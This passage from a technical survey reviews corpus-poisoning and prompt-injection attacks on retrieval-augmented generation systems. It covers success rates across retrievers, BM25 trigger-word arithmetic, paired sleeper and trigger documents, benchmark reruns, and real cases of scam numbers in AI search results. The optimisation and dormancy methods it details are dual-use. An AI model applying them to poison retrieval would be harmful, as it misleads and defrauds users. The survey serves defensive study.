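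Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) reran the original code in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* and got 80.1% for one passage against Contriever, close to the first result. They got 48.4% for a version of Contriever trained further on MS MARCO, where Zhong and colleagues had reported 0.5%. They suspect a typing error in the earlier paper. If they are right, training on labelled data protected Contriever much less than it appeared to in the 2023 results.

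Their measurements also suggest one reason Contriever is weak: HotFlip can raise an inner product by lengthening the document's vector. In one test, planted passages for Contriever had a vector length of 8.51, compared with 1.69 for normal passages. At those lengths, a planted passage with a cosine similarity of only 0.2 to the query scores as high as a normal passage that points in the same direction as the query. For Dragon+, a more robust retriever, the planted vectors were only 8% longer than normal ones.

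*Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025) offers a different explanation for the gap between Contriever and DPR. DPR encodes queries and documents with separate networks, and HotFlip uses only the gradient of the document encoder. This is less convincing as a general explanation, because many newer retrievers use one network for both and still resist the attack well.

### Newer dense retrievers

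Many recent dense retrievers use a large language model as the encoder. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) attacked six of these and two older designs, Contriever and BGE-M3, in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*. The attacker had white-box access and planted 50 passages in each corpus. The table shows the share of unseen queries for which at least one planted passage reached the top 20, averaged over five runs.

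| Retriever | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
| DIVER | 20.7% | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| Linq | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| ReasonEmbed | 11.9% | 10.1% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3 | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| ReasonIR | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| GTE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The differences among dense retrievers are as large as the gap Zhong and colleagues found between Contriever and BM25. Larger models may be harder to poison. In the Qwen3 family, attack success on HotpotQA fell from 25.1% with 0.6 billion parameters to 11.0% with 8 billion, although on Natural Questions the middle-sized model resisted the attack slightly better than the largest.

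Outsiders cannot say why GTE did so well because its developers have not published the details of its training. One possible cause is its attention mechanism, which lets each token's representation depend on both earlier and later tokens. However, a small Qwen3 model given the same mechanism and trained further did not become consistently more robust.

A rate of 0% means that HotFlip found no working passage within its budget, but one may still exist. The result also applies only to the broadest condition. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* tested a different set of nine retrievers, and its attack worked well on six of them when the target was narrowed to a single concept. The 2026 study left BM25 out of its attack tests because BM25 has no learned parameters for a gradient method to use.

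Under this condition, success depends heavily on knowing the retriever. Li and colleagues tested the passages optimised for each of the eight retrievers on all the others. Transfer stayed below 1% for every pairing and dataset, even with Contriever as the target. Zhong and colleagues found similar results in 2023, with less than 0.5% transfer between two versions of Contriever and none between different families. An attacker could instead train a surrogate, a model that imitates the hidden retriever, and optimise passages against that. Li and colleagues did not test this in their 2026 study, but they describe it as an open threat.

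An attacker has much less to guess about BM25. Its formula is public, its constants have common default values, and the attacker can estimate which words are rare. A document written for one BM25 index will therefore probably score well in another, as long as the competing documents are similar.

### Questions the attacker knows

BM25's advantage disappears once the attacker knows what the user will ask. Sung and colleagues tested this one query at a time. For each query, they planted five documents that each contained the full query followed by unrelated text from a prompt-injection benchmark, then checked whether any reached the top ten.

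| Retriever | SciFact | NFCorpus |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 100% | 87.6% |
| Latent semantic analysis | 100% | 82.4% |
| Hybrid of the two above | 100% | 91.0% |
| BGE-small | 100% | 98.8% |

On NFCorpus, the hybrid retriever returned planted documents for more queries than the lexical or dense retriever did alone. A document that opens with the query tends to rank near the top of both lists, so merging them does not push it down. With one planted document per query instead of five, exposure in the hybrid was still 100% on SciFact and 88.9% on NFCorpus.

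This hybrid combines BM25 with latent semantic analysis, a much older method than today's neural retrievers, so the test does not directly measure a modern hybrid. Still, BM25 and BGE-small each retrieved query copies for nearly every query when used alone, and there is little reason to expect a combination of them to do better.

The attacker does not need the whole question, since two random words from it were enough for 39.5% of the long SciFact queries in the hybrid test described earlier. Two words were enough for 84.8% of NFCorpus queries, but those queries average only about 2.5 usable words, so two words were the complete query in 57.6% of cases.

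A more realistic attacker would avoid copying the question. *ADMIT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attacks fact-checking systems, which retrieve evidence for a claim and judge whether the evidence supports it. A language model writes a false passage, and the attacker tests it alongside genuine evidence on a stand-in for the real system. If the verdict does not change, the model revises the passage. The attacker then adds a prefix to the passage, made of short search queries about the claim.

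The team planted one to five passages per claim and measured recall, the share of planted passages that reached the top five results. The table shows averages across four fact-checking datasets, and the dense retrievers use cosine similarity. Contriever-ms is Contriever trained further on MS MARCO.

| Retriever | One passage: with / without prefix | Five passages: with / without prefix |
|---|---|---|
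| BM25 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 86% |
| Contriever | 88% / 83% | 84% / 75% |
| Contriever-ms | 99% / 88% | 96% / 79% |
| BGE-large | 99% / 91% | 92% / 76% |

BM25 was the easiest of the four to poison, returning every planted passage on every dataset when the prefix was used. The original Contriever was the hardest to poison here, although it was the weakest against passages meant for every question. Its low average comes almost entirely from the HealthVer dataset, where it returned 55% of single passages with the prefix. Wu and colleagues attribute the uneven results there to spelling mistakes and informal wording in the dataset's claims.

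Retrieving a planted passage did not always produce a false verdict. The retriever returned the passage at least 99% of the time, but with one planted passage among five results, GPT-4o reversed its verdict on 43% of the claims in FEVER, a general dataset, and 23% of those in HealthVer.

ADMIT also shows that the wording of a prefix determines how broad the activation condition is. When the prefixes were specific to their claims, passages written for one claim turned up for another in 0.8% of cases on HealthVer and never on the other three datasets. With loose keywords such as "COVID-19", passages written for other claims affected 26% of the HealthVer claims. The very low rates may understate how often planted passages would turn up for an ordinary question on the same subject, because every claim in the test had its own planted passages competing for the same places and an ordinary question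 would have none.

*Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) compares BM25 and a dense retriever more directly, using the same 55 queries and 14 combinations of attack and planting position for both. The attacks did slightly better with the dense retriever, but almost all of the difference came from one attack, CORE-reasoning. The dense retriever ranked it about 2.2 places higher than BM25 did, and its top-five exposure was about 20 percentage points greater. The p-values for that attack were between 0.008 and 0.043. With 14 combinations, a strict correction for multiple tests would require a value below 0.0036, so even this difference is uncertain.

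### One trigger word under BM25

A trigger word falls between these cases because the attacker knows only one word of the query. Phantom found that repeating the trigger did not work against Contriever. Repetition can work against BM25, under conditions that follow from the BM25 formula.

In an example with invented values, a query has five words with inverse document frequencies of 8, 3, 2, 1 and 1, and the trigger is the word with the value of 8. A clean document contains each word once, and a planted document contains only the trigger, ten times. Both documents are of average length, and k₁ is 1.2. The scores use a common version of BM25 that multiplies everything by k₁ + 1, which doesn't change the rankings. A single mention of a word then adds exactly its inverse document frequency to the score, and ten mentions add 1.96 times as much.

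| Document | Trigger worth 8 | Trigger worth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, all five words once | 8 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 15 | 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 11 |
| Planted, trigger ten times | 8 × 1.96 = 15.7 | 4 × 1.96 = 7.9 |

The planted document wins narrowly in the first case and loses clearly in the second. A word has a value of 8 if it appears in about one document in 3,000, and a value of 4 if it appears in about one in 55. A rare product name could therefore work as a trigger where a common one would not.

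More repetition would not rescue the second attack. If v is the trigger's value, R is the total value of the other words and n is the number of repetitions, the planted document wins when

$$v\cdot\frac{(k_1+1)\,n}{n+k_1}>v+R$$

As n grows, the left side approaches (k₁ + 1)v, so the condition becomes k₁v > R. When k₁ is 1.2, the trigger must carry more than 45% of the query's total weight, however often the document repeats it. With ten repetitions, it must carry 51%. The trigger carries 53% in the first case and 36% in the second. A shorter document needs fewer repetitions to get close to the limit but cannot exceed it.

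The clean document in this example is a strong competitor because it contains every word of the query, but a real corpus may not contain such a document. In the company wiki, no clean page contains "hotel", "limit" and "Lisbon" together. A page containing only the word "Lisbon" repeated ten times would score 4.83 on that query by the first section's formula, well above the third-best clean page at 3.44.

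Competition can also be tougher than in the example. If the clean document mentions the trigger three times instead of once, its score rises from 15 to 19.6, and no amount of repetition can raise the planted document's score above 17.6. *GMTP* reports a similar difficulty with dense retrievers, which tended to return fewer planted documents when five had to serve every query containing "iPhone". One explanation it suggests is that clean documents containing the exact word were already close matches. Another is that five documents had to cover a wide range of queries, and the paper does not separate the two effects.

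The same arithmetic predicts which users will not retrieve the document. A rare product name carries all of the weight when it is the whole query, but much less in a long question with several other rare words. An attacker can add words that users are likely to combine with the trigger, but these also raise the document's score on queries that do not contain it. This is why the planted page in the wiki scored 2.50 on a question about Madrid.

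BM25 does make it easier for an attacker to keep a poisoned document dormant. A document containing only the trigger scores exactly zero on every query without it, so it would be almost perfectly dormant. To be useful to the attacker, the document also needs a false claim, and the ordinary words in that claim can match other queries, but the attacker can see which words those are. With a dense retriever, every document has some similarity to every query, and the attacker has to measure or optimise that similarity to find out whether the document will stay dormant.

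### Why a hybrid retriever can help

A hybrid retriever makes poisoning harder when the attacker's document ranks well in only one of the lists. Under reciprocal rank fusion, a document that ranks first in the dense list and is absent from the BM25 list scores 1/61, or 0.0164. A clean document that ranks 61st in both lists scores 2/121, or 0.0165, and so outranks it. If at least k clean documents rank 61st or better in both lists, the planted document misses the top k. Passages like those of Zhong and colleagues would probably fail against a hybrid retriever, because BM25 never ranked one in its top 20.

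A weighted sum works similarly, but the ranking depends on the weight α given to the dense score. If both scores run from 0 to 1, a planted document with a perfect dense score and no matching words gets α, while a clean document with 0.6 on each gets 0.6. The planted document ranks below the clean one when α is 0.5 and above it when α is 0.7.

A document that copies the user's question scores highly with both lexical and dense retrievers. The difference between them matters more when an attacker has optimised a document for a dense retriever and must also make it rank well under BM25.

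### Thornton's paired documents

Thornton tested this case in *Semantic Chameleon*, published in March 2026. Each attack uses two documents, a "sleeper" and a "trigger", a term that elsewhere in this subject refers to words. About half of the trigger document is ordinary text, and the rest is harmful advice, such as how to disable a login check. The sleeper is mostly legitimate text on the same subject, with a few phrases chosen to bring its vector close to the trigger's. A gradient search then changes up to 15% of the tokens in each document, with a limit on how unnatural the text may become.

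Thornton counts co-retrieval when both documents appear in the results for the target query. To succeed overall, an attack must also pass the 30% dormancy test described earlier. The first attack optimises only for vector similarity. The joint attack also optimises for word overlap with the target query and favours words from that query as replacements. The hybrid retriever uses a weighted sum of lexical and dense scores, and the corpus is a set of security questions and answers from Stack Exchange.

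| Attack | Retriever | Corpus | Attacks | Co-retrieval | Dormant | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector similarity only | Vector search | 67,941 | 50 | 38% | 48% or 62% | 6% |
| Vector similarity only | Hybrid, α = 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 | 67,941 | 50 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Joint | Hybrid, α = 0.7 | 2,000 | 25 | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Joint | Hybrid, α = 0.5 | 2,000 | 25 | 100% | 36% | 36% |
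| Joint | Hybrid, α = 0.3 | 2,000 | 25 | 100% | 44% | 44% |

The main evidence that a hybrid retriever helps is the fall from 19 successful retrievals in 50 to none. The 100% dormancy in the same row does not show that the attack succeeded, because documents that fail to appear for their target query have had no chance to do harm. Two of Thornton's tables give different figures for dormancy under vector search, 31 of 50 and 24 of 50.

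Against vector search, the simpler attack achieved co-retrieval 38% of the time and overall success, which also requires dormancy, 6% of the time (3 attacks in 50). Against a hybrid retriever, both rates fell to 0%, but the joint attack raised co-retrieval to 100% and overall success to between 20 and 44%. On these numbers, the joint attack did better against a hybrid retriever than the simpler attack did against vector search. Thornton concludes that a hybrid retriever makes poisoning significantly harder for a capable attacker, but that conclusion compares the 38% co-retrieval rate for vector search with the joint attack's 20 to 44% overall success rate.

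That comparison isn't fair either, because the joint attack was tested on a corpus about one thirty-fourth the size, which usually makes retrieval easier and dormancy harder. Thornton did not test the joint attack on plain vector search or on the full corpus, so the attack's 100% co-retrieval could come from the better method, the smaller corpus or both.

The 25 Wikipedia attacks from the first section suggest that the corpus matters a great deal. They did not target BM25, yet vector search and all three hybrid settings retrieved both documents for the target query every time. On the security corpus, the same kind of attack had a 0% success rate against hybrid retrievers. Adding BM25 gives the planted pair little extra competition when few clean documents match the question in either words or meaning, so the 0% result is specific to a corpus with many relevant alternatives.

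### What the lexical half contributes

Thornton attributes the 0% to the gradient search, which raises vector similarity without adding the exact words that BM25 matches. This can only be part of the explanation, because the printed sample of a trigger document shares at least two of the main words in its target query. Thornton also tried adding keywords, at up to 15% of a document's tokens, and none of 25 configurations achieved co-retrieval. This is surprising because Sung and colleagues found that two random query words were often enough. Thornton's criterion was stricter, since it required two particular documents in the top five rather than any of five in the top ten, but it is unclear whether this explains the whole difference.

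Requiring both documents may also understate how often harmful text was retrieved. In 36 of the 50 attacks on vector search, at least one of the two documents reached the top five. The trigger document contains all of the harmful advice, and when Thornton gave five language models the sleeper without it, none produced harmful output. Thornton did not test the trigger document alone, so the experiments do not show that it needs the sleeper. If it can cause harmful output by itself, some of the attacks counted as failures would have been dangerous.

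The joint attack succeeded more often as BM25 gained weight, from 20% at α = 0.7 to 44% at α = 0.3. Co-retrieval was 100% at every setting, so the whole increase came from better dormancy, although Thornton attributes it to BM25's weakness against added keywords. This fits the earlier point about lexical scores, because a document optimised for the words of one query scores lower on queries without those words. A heavier BM25 component may therefore help the attacker keep the pair from being retrieved for other queries. With 25 attacks at each setting, the difference is only six successes and could be due to chance.

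Thornton recommends an α of 0.5 or less, but the experiments offer little support for choosing that over 0.7. Both settings stopped every attack that ignored BM25 on the security corpus, and the joint attack did worst at 0.7. Thornton also didn't measure how α affects the quality of ordinary search results.

### How strict the dormancy test was

Thornton calls the 30% dormancy limit "deliberately generous" and suggests that production systems would use a limit below 5%. With five benign queries per scenario, a 5% limit would allow no unwanted retrievals. In the joint attacks, the average retrieval rate on benign queries was between 39% and 54%. The number of successful pairs that would pass the stricter limit is unknown.

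On Wikipedia, dormancy also failed every time with a hybrid retriever, and the small sample was not the only reason. In an earlier pilot on the full collection of 96,561 articles, all nine attacks also reached their target, but the poisoned documents appeared for 50 to 70% of benign queries. That rate is lower than in the small sample but still far above the limit.

The pilot's nine attacks on the security corpus show the same conflict between staying dormant and being retrieved for the target query, this time within one collection. Documents about bypassing a login stayed dormant in all three attempts, but the pair was never retrieved together for its target query. Documents about extracting data were retrieved for theirs every time but never stayed dormant. Only one of the nine attacks, an attempt to override a model's instructions, met both criteria. The experimenter chose the benign queries,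 so the results give only a rough idea of how often real users would see the documents.

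## Do the attacks still work outside the original experiments?

Most success rates so far come from the teams that designed the attacks, and each team chose its own questions, retriever and generator. In May 2025, Zhang and colleagues released RAG Security Bench, which runs 13 attacks under the same conditions. Some did much worse than in their original papers, and the success rates of nearly all of them fell sharply when the corpus contained a few more correct texts on the target question.

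### Thirteen attacks under the same conditions

The benchmark's default system uses Contriever with cosine similarity, returns five texts and has GPT-4o-mini write the answer. GPT-4o-mini also judges whether the attack succeeded. Each of the three attack categories has 100 target questions, and the benchmark excludes any question for which the system gave the attacker's answer without an attack.

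The first seven attacks in the table are meant to produce a chosen wrong answer. The blockers are meant to produce the reply "I don't know", as are the last three attacks when the query contains a trigger.

| Attack | NQ | HotpotQA | MS MARCO | SQuAD | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62% | 81% | 81% | 91% | 65% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 64% | 79% | 78% | 89% | 68% |
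| AGGD | 51% | 82% | 63% | 91% | 68% |
| Prompt injection, black-box | 94% | 99% | 90% | 100% | 94% |
| Prompt injection, white-box | 97% | 100% | 93% | 99% | 96% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 89% | 100% | 76% | 99% | 84% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 88% | 99% | 96% | 96% | 91% |
| Blocker with an instruction | 85% | 100% | 68% | 100% | 80% |
| Blocker written by a model | 87% | 95% | 62% | 99% | 71% |
| Blocker from a token search | 59% | 69% | 35% | 80% | 51% |
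| AgentPoison | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% or 100% |
| BadRAG | 35% | 30% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Phantom | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

AGGD is a variant of white-box PoisonedRAG with a more efficient token search. The prompt injection attacks are just instructions to the generator to give the wrong answer, and they matched or outperformed most of the elaborate methods.

The benchmark reports two conflicting results for AgentPoison on BoolQ. The main table gives 0% success and 100% accuracy, while a later table gives 100% success and 0% accuracy for the same test. The two figures are probably swapped in the main table, so the BoolQ failure mentioned in the first section may not have happened.

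AgentPoison's 99% on Natural Questions also depends on the generous assumption that its optimised trigger is already in the user's query. The benchmark inserts the trigger, even though Zhang and colleagues excluded PR-Attack because its attacker has to alter the query.

Five of the benchmark's eight authors also wrote the CorruptRAG paper, and CorruptRAG does well in the benchmark. It appears to have been given more planted texts than it was designed to use. CorruptRAG-AS was designed to use one per question, but it has a perfect F1 on HotpotQA, which is possible with five retrieved texts only if the attacker planted exactly five per question. The ranking has some outside support, since CorruptRAG-AK was also the strongest attack on frontier models in *DenialRAG*'s tests.

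### The gap with the original papers

When Zhang and colleagues ran the original code for black-box PoisonedRAG, it reached 62% on Natural Questions, compared with the 97% that Zou and colleagues reported (see the first section). Retrieval was nearly perfect, so Zhang's team looked for the cause in the misleading passages, which they had generated with GPT-4o-mini to save money. One run on this dataset cost about $10 with that model and would have cost about $390 with GPT-4.

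The attack's success depended heavily on which model wrote the passages. With the same generator, the success rate rose to 73% when GPT-4.1-mini wrote them, 79% with GPT-4 and 84% with GPT-4.1. GPT-4o-mini often failed to produce a working passage within the maximum number of attempts.

This explains much of the gap, but not all of it. The fairest comparison is between the 80% found with GPT-4 as both writer and generator and the 92% that Zou and colleagues found when they read GPT-4's answers themselves. The remaining 12 points could be due to the different target questions, the different wrong answers, or the use of a model to judge the later results.

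BadRAG and Phantom failed for a different reason, the similarity measure. When Zhang and colleagues replaced cosine similarity with the inner product, success on Natural Questions rose from 35% to 81% for BadRAG and from 0% to 97% for Phantom. BadRAG reached 77% on HotpotQA and 72% on MS MARCO, and Phantom reached 97% on both. These rates roughly match those in the original papers. The change probably helped because HotFlip tends to lengthen vectors, which can raise the inner product but not cosine similarity.

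The extra runs largely answer this question for Contriever, and they show how much the original results depended on a setting that the system's operator controls. It remains open whether an attacker who expects cosine similarity could design a trigger-word document that works under it.

Another weakness of the trigger results is that they count "I don't know" as a success for the attacker, though it is also the proper reply when the retrieved texts don't contain the answer. BadRAG and Phantom both score 35% on Natural Questions with ANCE as the retriever and cosine similarity, but the retriever returned practically none of their planted texts, so the attacks cannot have caused those refusals. BadRAG's 35% with Contriever is more credible because planted texts made up 37% of the retrieved results.

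### More correct texts on the same question

Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini write extra texts that support the correct answer, each beginning with a copy of the target question. They added five per question in a medium expansion and 30 in a large one. The medium expansion of Natural Questions added 500 texts to 2.68 million, so the corpus barely grew.

The table gives the share of retrieved texts that were planted, followed by the success rate. The last column comes from a test with conversations, described below.

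| Attack | Original NQ | 5 correct texts added | 30 correct texts added | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 96% / 62% | 48% / 11% | 19% / 3% | 65% / 44% |
| Prompt injection, black-box | 91% / 94% | 20% / 16% | 8% / 8% | 52% / 17% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 86% / 89% | 7% / 14% | 0% / 0% | 49% / 34% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 95% / 88% | 40% / 50% | 17% / 20% | 64% / 48% |
| Blocker written by a model | 83% / 87% | 25% / 5% | 14% / 4% | 54% / 21% |
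| AgentPoison | 100% / 99% | 9% / 5% | 0% / 3% | 0% / 30% |
| BadRAG | 37% / 35% | 0% / 1% | 0% / 1% | 0% / 20% |
| Phantom | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 20% |

The threshold from the first section explains the fall in retrieval. For most of the original questions, only one of the five best clean texts supported the correct answer, so the fifth, which sets the threshold, was easy to outrank.

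Suppose a system retrieves the five highest-scoring texts for a question. The five best clean texts score 0.72, 0.62, 0.60, 0.58 and 0.55, and the attacker's five texts score 0.87, 0.85, 0.84, 0.80 and 0.79, so the system retrieves only planted texts. If someone then adds five correct texts that score 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.83 and 0.81, the score that a single planted text must beat to reach the top five rises from 0.55 to 0.81. Three planted texts score above 0.81, but only the best two are retrieved, because planted texts also displace one another.

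AgentPoison fails at this stage. Its planted share falls from 100% to 9%, and its success rate from 99% to 5%. The attack relies on an otherwise empty region of the embedding space. If the copied questions included the trigger, as the description of the expansion suggests, the new correct texts would also have landed in that region, and a real corpus would contain almost no such texts.

PoisonedRAG fails mainly at the generator. After the medium expansion, its texts still fill nearly half of the retrieved places, but its success rate drops from 62% to 11%. Zou and colleagues found 76% success with two planted texts out of five and 84% with three. In their test, the other texts mostly gave the generator little help, whereas here they repeat the correct answer. CorruptRAG-AK fills fewer places than PoisonedRAG but succeeds 50% of the time, probably because its texts discredit the correct ones.

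The protection also varies with the retriever. With Contriever trained further on MS MARCO, CorruptRAG-AS still succeeded on 66% of the questions after the medium expansion, and black-box prompt injection on 50%. Even with the inner product, Phantom's success rate fell from 97% on the original corpus to 0%.

Retrieving more texts defends against the attacks less effectively than adding correct ones. On the original Natural Questions corpus, most attacks stayed effective as k increased because the additional texts were mostly irrelevant.

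These results are close to the best that redundancy can achieve. Few real documents open with the exact question a user will ask, and an administrator who writes thirty such documents for one question has to know which question to protect. Even with this protection, CorruptRAG-AK succeeded on 44% of the MS MARCO questions.

### Conversations and selective retrieval

Users often ask a question in the middle of a conversation. To test the attacks in this setting, Zhang and colleagues had a model turn each target question into a five-turn dialogue. The names and key terms appear in the first four turns, and the last question refers back to them with pronouns. The system rewrites the last question to make sense on its own, then searches with the rewritten version.

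The planted text from targeted attacks was retrieved less often because the new wording no longer matched the question it contained. Black-box prompt injection weakened further at the generator. It kept 52% of the places in the retrieved results, but its success rate fell from 94% to 17%, possibly because its instruction refers to the original question, which the user never asked in that form. The earlier turns may also have helped the generator resist the attack, because the model that wrote the dialogues had access to the correct answer.

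The trigger attacks' planted texts no longer appeared in the retrieval results. The attacks' reported success rates of 20 to 30% with GPT-4o-mini come from counting ordinary refusals as successes, and this error is larger with other generators. Phantom is scored as succeeding 73% of the time with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although none of its planted texts were retrieved. A trigger attack can therefore fail completely in a conversation and still seem to have improved.

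Some systems, such as FLARE, search only when they need to. FLARE first lets the model answer from memory and searches only if the model assigns that answer a low probability. With FLARE, PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 62% to 11%, CorruptRAG-AK's from 88% to 12%, and AgentPoison's from 99% to 1%. The system seldom searched, so the planted texts might have been as effective as before when retrieved.

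Adaptive-RAG also decides whether to search, but with a separate classifier that examines the question. It offered almost no protection, with attack success rates of 55% for PoisonedRAG, 83% for CorruptRAG-AK and 100% for AgentPoison. Zhang and colleagues recommend adaptive retrieval as a defence, but their results support only FLARE's version. FLARE also loses some of the benefit of retrieval. In the large expansion, where good texts were plentiful, it answered 77% of the questions correctly under black-box PoisonedRAG, compared with 89% for the ordinary system. FLARE would still have to search for anything the model could not have learned in training, such as a company's hotel limit in Lisbon.

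In tests on an agent that answers multi-step questions, attack success depended most on the language model. AgentPoison, which was designed for agents, succeeded 83% of the time with GPT-4o, 35% with GPT-4o-mini and 4% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. PoisonedRAG, adapted to the same agent, succeeded 47% of the time with Claude.

All of these generators date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones still follow false documents. *RAGSTRESS* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, on documents with errors that no attacker had optimised. Documents with false or contradictory claims overturned 25 to 72% of the answers that models got right with clean documents. In those tests, every retrieved document had the same kind of error, so the models had no correct text to compare them with.

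### Chunking and reranking

Benchmark corpora usually consist of short passages, which a system can index whole. A planted wiki page may be much longer, in which case the software splits it into chunks at points the attacker does not choose. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confundo* that a split in the middle of a poisoned text can separate the part that attracts the retriever from the part that misleads the generator. They found that existing attacks were far less effective when documents were split this way, and that slightly rewording the question could halve their success.

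*When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares a simple system with one that also divides documents into chunks and reranks the results. The comparison covers three datasets and six generators.

| Attack | Retriever and generator only | With chunking and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 84–93% | 12–17% |
| RAG Paradox | 85–94% | 14–24% |
| Joint-GCG | 88–96% | 27–37% |
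| CRCP | 90–96% | 89–96% |

CRCP is the team's own attack. Joint-GCG optimises one text against the retriever and the generator together, but not against the reranker between them.

To measure the effect of chunking alone, Nie and colleagues divide the similarity of the best chunk by that of the whole document:

$$\text{SRR}=\frac{\max_{c}\ s(q,c)}{s(q,D_{adv})}$$

Here c runs over the chunks of the poisoned document D_adv. A value of 1 means one chunk is as close to the question as the whole document was. With 128-character chunks, the median for PoisonedRAG was 0.32. The team estimates that a chunk needs a value of about 0.70 to survive reranking reliably, and CRCP scored 0.81.

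A chunk of that size holds only about 20 words, fewer than the 30-word passage in a typical PoisonedRAG text, even before the question is added. With 512-character chunks, the median for PoisonedRAG was about 0.71, just above the estimated requirement.

The reranker must therefore account for some of the failures with larger chunks, but the experiments do not show how many. Nie and colleagues write that removing the reranker term from CRCP's objective reduced success the most, but their table shows a drop from 92% to 56% without that term and to 43% without the term that keeps each chunk coherent. It is also odd for a reranker that favours passages that answer the question to reject a text that opens with the question and then answers it, unless chunking has already separated the question from the answer.

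CRCP succeeds by making each chunk work on its own, with some relevant context, an answer and the misleading claim. The attacker optimises the text across different chunk sizes and boundaries, and against a stand-in for the reranker. The success rate fell to 80 to 86% with small chunks of 128 characters, and to 70 to 77% when the system computed the vectors before splitting the document.

Confundo trains a language model to write the poisoned texts. The training rewards texts that rank highly in several stand-in retrievers, mislead a stand-in generator, still work after rewording and processing, and read naturally. The attacker needs no access to the real system. Hu and colleagues report that Confundo is up to 1.68 times as successful as earlier attacks at producing a chosen wrong answer.

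Both teams were presenting a new attack, which gave them a reason to make the old ones look weak. Still, they agree that an attack tuned to a retriever alone can fail in an ordinary pipeline, and that an attacker who plans for the pipeline can recover most of the lost effectiveness. Chunking would do little to weaken a planted page that states a false hotel limit in one short sentence.

### Several attackers and one question

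More than one attacker may target the questions most worth poisoning. *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces *PoisonArena*, a benchmark in which two or more attackers plant texts for the same question, each promoting a different wrong answer. The researchers rotate the answers among the attackers so that none benefits from an easier one.

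| Attack | Success alone | Success against rivals | Retrieval F1 against rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GASLITE | 87.2% | 57.7% | 0.996 |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 84.2% | 12.3% | 0.177 |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 73.8% | 7.6% | 0.103 |
| AdvDecoding | 49.0% | 10.6% | 0.160 |
| Zhong and colleagues' attack | 41.4% | 6.2% | 0.276 |
| ContentPoison | 36.0% | 0.8% | 0.008 |
| GARAG | 7.0% | 0.6% | 0.015 |

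Part of this drop is unavoidable because normally only one answer can win, so four equally strong attackers could expect at most 25% each. The change in the attacks' ranking is more informative, since AdvDecoding is much weaker than black-box PoisonedRAG when each attacks alone but beats it when the two compete.

Most of the losing attacks fail because their texts are not retrieved. GASLITE, the attack from *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, optimises its texts so strongly for similarity that they take nearly all the places in the retrieved results. Each attack's texts also raise the similarity score that the others need to be retrieved, as the correct texts do in the expanded corpora. AdvDecoding's misleading passage is weaker than PoisonedRAG's, but its method of getting the passage retrieved is better.

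The team summarises each attack's strength as a number θ, using the Bradley–Terry model, in which attack i beats attack j with probability

$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_j}}$$

GASLITE has a θ of 1.69 and black-box PoisonedRAG has −0.23, which gives GASLITE an 87% chance of beating it. Planting texts second can also help an attack. ContentPoison succeeded 40% of the time when it went after Zhong and colleagues' attack with access to that attack's texts, 10% of the time when both planted their texts simultaneously, and never when it went first.

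Chen and colleagues also tested question wordings that the attackers had not optimised for. White-box PoisonedRAG succeeded 87% of the time when it was the only attack and 7% when it competed with others, while the simpler black-box version fell from 73% to 12%. Copying the question, as the black-box version does, apparently holds up better against competing attacks than fitting a text closely to one retriever.

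### Deployed systems

Planted web content can reach commercial AI search tools. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes a demonstration in which researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that these tools often cite. Four tools that search the English-language web cited the concept within a week. Posts on other topics mostly had no such effect. We would expect this from the threshold, since an invented concept has no honest pages competing with it, but the result could have other causes.

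Outside research, the best-documented cases involve fake customer-support numbers. OECD's *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025), an entry in an AI incident monitor, records that Google's AI summaries repeatedly displayed fraudulent numbers and that victims reported losing money. It does not establish how the numbers got into the summaries.

The security company Aurascape said in a Business Wire announcement that scammers had placed their phone numbers on hacked government and university sites, WordPress blogs, YouTube descriptions and Yelp reviews. When its researchers asked an AI assistant for the official Emirates reservations number, the assistant gave them the number of a scam call centre. A question about booking with British Airways produced the same number.

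Aurascape has a commercial interest in such findings, and an independent check was inconclusive. Gizmodo ran a few quick tests and could not get a fake number. Perplexity sent the reporter to the airline's website and warned that numbers in search results and PDFs are often spam. Perplexity may have fixed the problem by then, or its answers may vary.

Graphika found similar material in ordinary search results. Scammers had put PDF "support guides" filled with phone numbers and common search phrases on 14 websites that they had probably hacked. Adding search phrases is a crude version of copying the question, as in PoisonedRAG, and requires no knowledge of any model.

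Pranksters and activists have also had some success. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) reports that a coordinated false story once led DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The article links such efforts to a Reddit group with 46,000 followers, founded in January 2026.

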